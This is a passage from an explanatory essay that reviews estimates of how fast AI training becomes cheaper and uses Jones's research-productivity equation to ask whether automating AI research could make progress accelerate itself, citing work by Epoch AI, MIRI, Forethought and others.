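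Estimates of how fast training is getting cheaper depend heavily on the performance level chosen, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains. Early methods can reach a low level with somewhat more compute, so better methods seem to matter little. Early methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach a high level, so better methods seem to account for all the progress. Epoch AI found that the choice of level alone can change the estimate about tenfold.

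There are also few models near any one performance level, so a single unusual pair can produce an implausible rate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 used roughly a fifth of the training compute for similar performance. If that were a trend, it would be a fivefold gain every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who gave this example in a February 2026 review of the evidence, doubts that the gap reflects any real progress in methods.

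The other way is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once, so that capability depends on both compute and release date. The best-known example is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts the next token) from its size and training data, and added a term for time:

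L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. If a and b are zero, this is an ordinary scaling law. If they are positive, reaching the same loss takes fewer parameters and fewer tokens each year. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls at the rate a + b.

Ho and colleagues fitted versions of this formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a fall of about 2.7 times a year, which most people round to 3. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from about 6 times a year down to 1.8. Their later conference version has a wider interval of 2 to 22 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out reinforcement learning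 and other later stages, which now account for much of a model's ability.

They also checked whether progress had sped up, letting the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020, and comparing the periods before and after. The rate was always somewhat faster afterwards, but the difference was large only for 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They found no strong sign of a dramatic speed-up, though with so little data they could have missed a modest one.

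### Estimates for recent models

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure that includes the later stages of training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports each model's *time horizon*: the length of task, timed by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. If the horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to an elasticity γ, then

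efficiency growth = (horizon growth ÷ γ) − compute growth

with each growth rate in natural logarithms per year, where 0.69 is a doubling. To estimate γ, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since all the models in a family share the same methods, and got about 0.45.

In round numbers, a horizon that doubles every seven months has a logarithmic growth rate of 1.19 a year, and compute that grows 4.5-fold a year has a rate of 1.50. If γ is 0.45, the rate for efficiency is 1.14, or about 3-fold growth a year. Whitfill and colleagues' own data gave 3.5-fold. The same round numbers give 2.4-fold growth if γ is 0.5 and 4.3-fold if it is 0.4. Data on two families of models cannot determine γ that precisely, and the 95% interval for efficiency growth runs from 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

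*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar estimate with a broader measure of capability, a single score that combines 38 benchmarks using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute raised the score by 0.168 on average. Among frontier models, the part of the score that compute did not explain rose by 0.297 a year. The exponential of 0.297/0.168 is about 6, which implies that the training compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of about 6 a year. That factor is 4 using the slope from Llama 2 alone and 20 using the slope from Llama 3.1 alone.

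The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It uses the method of fixed levels. For each level on an index of model capability, it takes the models that set a new record for the least training compute and fits a line through them. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement shows it falling about 60-fold. The author expected a fall of only about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

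After reviewing most of this work, Anson Ho's best guess was that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Ho checked this by comparing GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That comparison implies a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

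| Source | Models covered | Method | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023, pre-training only | Statistical model of loss | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Statistical model of time horizon | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Up to 2025 | Statistical model of combined benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Least compute at fixed levels | 16–60× | 2–200×, for the next year |
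| Epoch AI | Up to early 2026 | Judgement from the evidence | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are confidence intervals and others are one person's credible range. None of the estimates covers the later stages of training well, because companies rarely publish how much compute those stages use. Ho found only one company figure for those stages, a factor of 3 per year from Anthropic, which called it informal and gave no reasoning.

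### Catching up is faster than moving ahead

MIRI's 60-fold rate is for *catch-up* progress, meaning how quickly it gets cheaper to reach a level that some model has already reached. A frontier developer instead needs to know how much its next, largest run will gain from better methods. There are several reasons to expect catch-up progress to be faster than progress at the frontier.

A developer trying to be first to a new level has little reason to get there cheaply, but later developers do. They also know that the level is reachable and which tests define it, so they can choose data to suit those tests. The method also counts only record-holders, so if twenty companies aim at a level and one finds an unusually cheap way to reach it, that company's model determines the trend line.

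Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, probably matters most. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model using 3% of its training compute. Analysts normally count only the small model's training compute, not the larger model's, which understates the compute required. Distillation cannot help in the same way at the frontier, where no stronger model exists to learn from.

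*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) compares the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model with the compute that 2024 methods would save in matching a 2020 model. If an improvement works equally well at every scale, the two are the same. If it works better in large runs, 2020 methods would need far more compute to match the 2024 model, while 2024 methods would save only a modest amount on the smaller 2020 model. Progress would then look faster at the frontier than in catching up. So far, distillation and the other advantages of coming second seem to outweigh this effect, since the estimates for frontier models are mostly lower than MIRI's.

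The 60-fold rate is therefore a poor guide to the compute multipliers in premise 3, which a developer applies to its own biggest run, but a better guide to how quickly rivals can narrow the developer's lead.

### The GPT-2 case

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This looks like the cleanest test available, because the level is fixed and anyone can repeat the new run. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) discusses one such run in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and its details show how much a single ratio can leave out.

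OpenAI trained GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. Seven years later, nanochat, a small training program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours on eight H100 chips, for $73. Training time fell 56-fold, chip-hours 224-fold and cost about 600-fold. Only the drop in cost is close to Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 700, so their figure probably reflects newer chips as well as better methods.

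Byrnes suggested how the 600-fold fall might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Software that makes fuller use of the chips | 2.5× |
| Better training data | 8× |

Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce the FLOP needed. Together they cut it 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year, so algorithmic efficiency in the strict sense grew far more slowly than the 2.5-fold a year that the headline figure suggests. Byrnes chose these factors to show that a 600-fold fall was plausible, rather than measuring them. The hardware factor has a source, but the split among the other three is a guess.

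### What the gains consist of

Anson Ho's best guess is that training methods become 10 times more efficient each year. At that rate, the methods behind DeepSeek's V3 should be about a million times more efficient than those behind OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho found this odd because the two models have broadly similar designs. One explanation is that much of the gain comes from better data, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) and as Patel and Han concluded from experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). Another is that a few improvements in method become more valuable as training runs grow.

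The main evidence for the second explanation comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They did not compare published models, whose data, size and methods all differ at once. They trained their own, using three designs:

- A modern Transformer with the usual current components. A Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones.
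- A "retro" Transformer, the same except that four components (such as the way it encodes the position of each word) went back to versions from around 2017.
- An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, the leading design for language before the Transformer. It reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward.

The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The researchers tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) across the range of sizes, then compared how much compute each design needed to reach the same loss.

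The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run. According to Anson Ho's account of the paper's first version, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3×10¹⁶. In the revised version, the gap is 7.9 times at a loss of 3.4 and 29 times at a loss of 2.5, which is harder to reach. Years of refinements somewhat reduced the compute the Transformer needed at every size, but the modern and retro Transformers improved with scale at almost the same rate.

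Since the advantage grows with compute, one can extend it to the sizes of real training runs. A power law through the two points from the first version makes the gain proportional to compute raised to the power 0.42. At 10²³ FLOP, that comes to about 14,000 times. Extending the paper's fitted curve instead, Ho got more than 20,000. Gundlach and colleagues' own reconstruction is more cautious. It also includes gains from other sources, such as mixture-of-experts designs, and stops at the 1.3×10²² FLOP they take as typical of notable models in 2023:

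| Change | Gain over an LSTM at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The rebalancing corrected a mistake in earlier advice. In 2020, researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind found, in its work on the Chinchilla model, that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Following Kaplan's advice made small runs only slightly less efficient, but the loss grew with scale.

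Together, these two scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. All other improvements contributed a factor of 2.6 over eleven years. The total gain averages 2.1 times a year, not far below the 2.8 that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, but the sources of the gain differ greatly between the two estimates. Ho and colleagues put the Transformer's contribution at a factor of about 7, or a fifth of all progress, while Gundlach and colleagues put it at 72%.

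Many of the improvements in these experiments overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from each change since the LSTM predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in a small model, but combining the changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Small training runs also benefited much less than large ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have given only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would give over the same period.

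The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer discovers nothing new and trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency appears to rise 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the rate of progress is zero, because the mixture-of-experts model is about twice as efficient at every scale.

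The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. The LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying the results to 2023 models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, which turns small errors in the slope into enormous ones. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* listed for the 2026 ICML conference gives the total as 6,930 times, about twice the revised figure. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap. However, the two scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of the gains when Gundlach and colleagues made the difference in slopes 25% larger or smaller. They ran no experiments on data and left out everything since 2023, including reinforcement learning.

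### Two sceptics

Byrnes relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues' results to argue that the usual rates are misleading. Suppose a Transformer was N times more efficient than an LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times more efficient at the scale of 2025. If developers switched in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs, the statistical method would still show a further tenfold improvement in methods. Byrnes estimates that real improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total less than 10 times, or about 30% a year.

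Byrnes also doubts Amodei's guess of 4-fold a year, because he finds the resulting factor of 16,000 over seven years unbelievable. He suspects double counting. For example, when a company buys more chips, utilisation might drop from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data, and its engineers might then bring it back to 60%. That is real work, but anyone who records it as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain and also counts all the new chips has counted the same improvement twice.

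Part of this objection goes away because Amodei compared his figure with an older estimate that left out hardware and other efficiencies. If his 4 times a year includes hardware getting 1.3 times cheaper each year, about 3 times a year is left for everything else. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training large models, does not deny that better data and reasoning methods have improved AI a great deal. His argument is stronger against the idea that developers keep finding new algorithms at a steady exponential rate than against the claim that a given capability keeps getting cheaper, because better datasets also save developers compute.

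Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) raised a statistical problem with Ho and colleagues' 2024 method. Their formula treats every company in a given year as equally good at training, but some companies have better methods. A company also chooses how much compute and data to use after small experiments show how good its methods are.

This can bias the estimate in either direction. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes to data some improvements that came from the methods, and so underestimates progress. If companies with better methods use less data, it overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% in one case and 93% in the other.

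There is some evidence that Ho and colleagues' estimate is too high. The exponent β, which describes how strongly more data reduces loss, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but their fit gave 0.04. Because the exponential rate of progress is a coefficient divided by β, Whitfill's first-pass reading is that they overstated the rate about ninefold. Progress of 3 times a year would then be only about 13% a year. Ho and colleagues had attributed the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data, and Whitfill accepts that the two figures could differ for many other reasons. The 2025 estimates of 3.5 and 6 times a year avoid much of this problem because they measured the effect of compute within families of models that share the same methods, so a ninefold error looks unlikely. But they also assume that improvements work equally well at every scale, and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments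 suggest that the most important ones don't.

### Cheaper chips and cheaper answers

Hardware is also getting cheaper. According to the latest estimates, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, doubling roughly every two and a half years. If better methods also cut the computation needed to reach a fixed level by a factor of 3 each year, the dollar cost of reaching that level falls by a factor of about 3.9 a year. Most of that drop comes from better methods, and a company that already owns its chips benefits from cheaper hardware only when it buys new ones.

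The falling price of using a model does not measure the cost of training one, though people often quote it as if it did. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a 280-fold fall between late 2022 and late 2024 in the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 on MMLU, and warns that such figures are not directly comparable with estimates of training efficiency. Training costs can even rise while the price of use falls, when a developer spends more on training a small model to make its answers cheaper.

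*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the fall in prices comes from better methods. Using prices from April 2024 onwards, it finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. For open-weight models, which sell for little more than the cost of the chips because anyone can run them, the factor was about 3 a year after adjusting for the fall in hardware costs. That is close to the rate for pre-training, but Byrnes thinks the agreement is a coincidence, because he attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation from ever better frontier models.

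The newest attempt to combine the evidence, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), mixes both quantities. It gives half the weight to the estimate from open-weight prices, because Tadepalli needed to know how quickly AI systems that do research become cheaper to run. It splits the rest equally among Ho and colleagues' rate for language models, a similar rate for image classifiers, and the small part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that does not depend on scale. The average is a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

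The three training estimates alone average about 1.9 times a year, but they vary widely. Two are about 2.5 and 2.7, and the scale-independent one is only about 1.1. A developer whose training runs keep growing can expect roughly the higher figures. The lower figure may be closer for a developer whose compute stays fixed, unless its researchers find another improvement as large as the Transformer or keep finding better data.

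## The condition for a loop that speeds itself up

Training has become cheaper while developers kept adding researchers and chips, so the trend alone doesn't show whether the loop can speed itself up. Premise 5, that the gain per round is large enough and no slow-growing input limits it, depends on how much progress a given amount of research produces.

### Jones's equation

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed a formula for the growth of technology that many models of the AI loop now use. If A is algorithmic efficiency and L is research effort, it is

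gain in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant that reflects the productivity of each researcher. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the two exponents:

- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. Researchers who work at the same time repeat each other's experiments and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.7 times as fast.
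- β (beta) is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as much research as the last one.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the percentage gain per year:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

As A rises, the growth rate falls unless L rises enough to compensate. If λ and β are both 1, a team of fixed size takes twice as long for each doubling of efficiency as for the previous one, and the team must double in size with each doubling to keep a steady pace. More generally, if effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at a steady λ/β times that rate. This ratio is the *returns to research*, the number of doublings of efficiency gained from each doubling of cumulative research effort.

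Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. In Ord's derivation, the amount of AI labour is the compute that runs the AI systems, C, multiplied by their efficiency:

L = C × A

Putting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If the developer adds no chips, C stays constant and only the last term can change. Progress then speeds itself up if the returns to research, λ/β, exceed one, because the growth rate rises as A rises. If λ/β is below one, progress slows down.

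Writing L as C × A rests on two assumptions. One is that methods that make models cheaper to train also make an AI researcher cheaper to run, at the same rate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, assumes that training efficiency and running efficiency both double about every six months, a compromise between estimates of eight months for training and about four for running.

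The other is that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord, by contrast, criticises the equation for including growth in the supply of AI labour but not in its intelligence, so a developer that also made its AI systems smarter might do better than the equation predicts.

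### Three cases

If λ is 1, the returns to research are 1/β, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the last. The table shows the doubling times for three values of the returns, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

| Returns to research | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 59 months | 321 months |
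| 1 | the same | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.3 | 0.85 times | 22 months | 32 months |

The slowest of the three cases takes less than three times as long as the fastest to reach five doublings, a 32-fold gain, but ten times as long to reach ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000-fold. During the first year or two, outside observers would find it hard to tell which case they were seeing.

Forethought illustrates the condition with an example that needs no exponents. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and after two papers its efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two systems. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If they need 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. The dividing line is where each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last. The number of systems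 writing them has also doubled, so each doubling takes the same time.

In the accelerating version, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into eight months, or about 41 months in the table's third row. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes efficiency would become infinite. The usual view is that the formula would hold for a while and then fail as progress approached some limit, just as a growing population first follows an exponential curve and then levels off.

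The prediction that efficiency becomes infinite also depends partly on the choice of formula. If the growth rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of A rather than a power of A, efficiency would outgrow every exponential but always remain finite. The equation also treats every improvement as feeding back immediately, although each pass through the real loop takes time.

Progress below the threshold can still be fast. Forethought expects full automation to begin with a sudden jump in research effort, because a company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, and guesses that the doubling time might fall to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and returns are 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings give about a 30-fold improvement in under a year, which Forethought thinks may be similar to what the best AI systems now gain in a year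 from better software and more chips together. In the first year after automation, the size of the initial jump matters as much as the returns, but the returns determine what happens later.

The first row of the table is also a counterexample to Good's inference that machines able to design better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. With returns of 0.7, every generation of AI systems builds a better one, and efficiency eventually passes any given level. But each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and efficiency grows roughly as the elapsed time raised to the power 2.3, slower than any exponential. Good's conclusion also requires that each machine's advantage as a researcher outweigh the extra difficulty of the next improvement. Good might have replied that greater intelligence adds much more than extra labour does. The equation cannot rule that out, but it would be a claim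 about the size of the returns, which one would have to measure.

### Multiplying along a loop and adding across loops

Jones's equation has a single quantity for research effort, but real research needs people, experimental compute and money. Cunningham and colleagues give a rule that allows for several inputs. They draw each influence of one quantity on another as an arrow and label it with an elasticity. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along its arrows, and the strengths of separate loops add up. Growth accelerates if the total is more than one.

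The equation with AI labour contains two loops. In the first, higher efficiency directly affects the next gain, with an elasticity of 1 − β. In the second, higher efficiency raises AI labour in the same proportion, and labour affects the next gain with an elasticity of λ. The total elasticity is 1 − β + λ, which is more than one exactly when λ is larger than β.

When AI supplies only part of the research effort, the returns to research must be higher for progress to speed itself up. Suppose that 1% more AI labour adds only 0.5% to total research effort, because the rest comes from people and experiments. The second loop is then half as strong, so the returns to research must exceed two. With returns of 1.3, the product is 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is below one, so progress slows down. Returns slightly above one are therefore enough only if AI does nearly all the research.

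The 0.5 will change as AI systems learn to do more. Tadepalli therefore models research as a range of tasks, some of which only humans can do, and assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks below one. Tadepalli estimates this elasticity at 0.61. In this model, if AI can do half of the tasks, research output can never exceed about 6 times what the human researchers would produce alone, however many chips the developer has. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

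Raising the ceiling is not enough either, because a fixed stock of chips then has to cover more tasks. Tadepalli concludes that progress accelerates only if two returns each exceed one. *Efficiency returns* govern how fast the supply of AI labour grows, and *capability returns* govern how fast the ceiling rises. Forethought starts from AI that can do all the research, whereas in Tadepalli's model humans always do some tasks, and progress can still accelerate if the share of tasks left to them shrinks quickly enough.

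Higher output can also speed up research by paying for more of it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with this economic loop and technological loops, in which research in one sector helps research in others. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the technological and economic loops overcomes diminishing returns.

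An invented developer shows how two weak loops can do this together. For this developer, 1% more algorithmic efficiency or 1% more training compute means 1% more effective compute. Suppose that 1% more effective compute raises two things:

- The yearly gain in efficiency rises by 0.6%, because better models do better research.
- The yearly purchase of chips rises by 0.5%, because better models bring in more revenue.

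Suppose also that β is 1, so that efficiency has no other effect on its own gains. The software loop then has a strength of 0.6 and the money loop 0.5. If efficiency rises by 6% and the number of chips stays fixed, the yearly gain in efficiency rises by only 3.6%, so efficiency grows at a slower rate. If the number of chips rises by 5% and efficiency stays fixed, the developer's yearly chip purchases rise by only 2.5%, so its number of chips also grows at a slower rate.

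When both happen at once, effective compute rises by about 11%, the yearly gain in efficiency by 6.6%, and yearly chip purchases by 5.5%. Each yearly addition has risen by a larger percentage than the stock it adds to, so both growth rates go up. The combined strength is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, just above the threshold.

This is not self-sustaining acceleration in the strict sense, because the developer is buying chips. The sum also doesn't show how quickly the growth rates rise.

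Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, produced infinite growth within six years. The 5% figure suggests that the other loops can make a difference even if they are weak. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which is the hardest part to achieve.

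Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates that once AI does the research, the software loop has about a 50% chance of being able to sustain acceleration by itself, the chip technology loop about 65% and the chip production loop about 80%. Forethought considers acceleration even more likely when all three work together. These estimates are judgements, but their order is plausible because the chip production loop mostly requires building more factories, which depends less on finding new ideas.

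### Why a loop can pass the threshold and then fall below it

In Jones's equation, λ and β are constant, so a loop that accelerates now will accelerate forever. Cunningham and colleagues don't assume these are constant, and they expect *growth spurts*, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls.

One cause is that AI may improve some parts of training much more than others. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute on each of two processes, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Halving the compute that process uses cuts the total from 200 units to 150, which makes training a third more efficient. A second halving brings the total to 125, a gain of a fifth, and a third brings it to 112.5, a gain of a ninth. The elasticity of overall efficiency to progress on the improvable process equals that process's share of the compute, which falls from 50% to 11% over the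 three halvings. Each halving therefore weakens the loop, and because the other process still uses 100 units, overall efficiency can never more than double.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI may help most where checking results takes few resources, as when engineers try to make a model run faster. Checking a new model design takes many resources because it requires training the model. If so, the burst of faster progress could end when the easily checked improvements run out. Some of those, such as better chip utilisation, can also yield only limited gains.

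Elasticities can also rise. As AI systems take over tasks from people, each further improvement adds more to total research effort. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if this automation advances fast enough. A developer could therefore be below the threshold now and pass it later, or pass it briefly and drop back, so an estimate of the loop's strength now is weak evidence about its strength in a few years.

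### Estimates of the returns to research

The quickest way to estimate the returns is to divide the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency to triple each year, the rate Ho and colleagues found for pre-training. They also take research effort to triple each year, because staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the number of AI chips about threefold. This gives returns of ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

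That answer is only as reliable as the estimates of the two growth rates. If effort triples each year, the returns are 0.83 when efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and 2.1 when it grows 10-fold. Whether progress can accelerate therefore depends on how fast training is getting cheaper, which is disputed.

Older evidence from outside AI gives much lower figures. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the number of US researchers with total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew 1.4% a year while research effort grew about 5%. Assuming no duplicated work, they estimated β at about 3.1, so the returns were about 0.32. In a loop with returns that low, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the one before.

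Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted a version of Jones's equation with random variation to the same data and got about 0.25. They also found that the number of researchers and productivity had risen almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. For separating λ from β, the 66 yearly observations carry about as much information as three independent ones. The data could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity, so the estimate depends on assuming that research drives growth.

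For software, Erdil and colleagues' best data came from Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013. They measured effort by the number of tests run each day, and efficiency by how much less computing the program needed to play equally well. They estimated returns of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data are compatible with a value of one. Dividing the growth in efficiency (55% a year) by the growth in testing (23%) would have given 2.4, but that method works well only when growth is steady or there is little duplicated work, and neither was true for Stockfish.

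For four other kinds of software, the only data on progress was a single average rate of improvement for each, and effort was measured by the number of people who had written papers in the field. The estimation started from a very wide range of possible values and used the data to narrow it.

| Field | Years | Returns to research | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
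| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (testing whether a logical formula can be true) | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above one, and that field has little to do with training AI models. The computer vision estimate is the most relevant to AI, and Forethought relies on it most. Forethought argues that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, so progress could accelerate if AI took over the research. It adds that Epoch AI's preliminary internal analysis pointed to returns at least as high for language models, and that efficiency estimates leave out new capabilities, which may matter more than efficiency gains. It also acknowledges that the vision data measure training efficiency, whereas the argument depends on systems becoming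 more efficient to run.

The estimates fall on both sides of one for several reasons:

- **Who counts as a researcher.** In a young field, the number of people working at the frontier can grow much faster than the number who publish anything on the subject. Counting the smaller group therefore tends to give lower returns.
- **Missing inputs.** The author counts leave out experimental compute, which also grew. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from chips, and a loop with a fixed number of chips would not get that part.
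- **The starting assumption.** Before Erdil and colleagues added any data on the four fields, the middle of their range was exactly one. Weak data leave the answer close to where it started. For linear programming, simple division gives 1.5, and their method gives 1.08.

The first two reasons suggest that the figures above one are somewhat too high for a developer with a fixed stock of chips. But all these figures omit new capabilities. Including them would raise the figures, though no one has a good measure of them.

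Tadepalli's October 2026 estimate, the newest, puts the efficiency returns for AI at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli estimated the capability returns at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, by combining data on how long research tasks take people with METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If these figures are right, the supply of AI labour is more likely to hold back acceleration than the range of tasks AI can do. A shortage of compute for training or experiments would make acceleration harder, but the model doesn't include one.

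Tadepalli drew values at random from these ranges many times, and progress accelerated in 49% of the draws. Nearly half of the uncertainty came from the rate at which efficiency improves. Progress never accelerated in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency improvements, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

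## How much AI systems speed up their own training

Whether AI progress accelerates itself depends partly on how much research a better model adds. AI systems have found some ways to speed up training. The clearest documented case is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer code. The company's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini's training code. This made that step 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training time by 1%.

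The overall gain was small because the step was a small part of the run. A step that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time. If that shortened the whole run by 1%, the step had taken up about 5% of it, so even eliminating the step's running time would have saved only 5%. Saving 1% on a $1 billion run is worth $10 million, probably many times the cost of finding the improvement. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, a 1% gain equals about three days of progress.

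AlphaEvolve also recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity by scheduling jobs better, and it made a widely used GPU routine up to 32.5% faster. These gains come from using chips more fully, so they are limited. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's chips and listed outside customers, including the payments company Klarna, which had doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models with it. The update does not include a new figure for Gemini's training. Klarna may have gained more than Google because its code had more room for improvement.

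Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code leaves to improve, and cautions against reading it as a real-world gain in training speed.

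Agents can also carry out a whole research project when someone else sets the goal and the scoring. Anthropic had a team of agents work on how far a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

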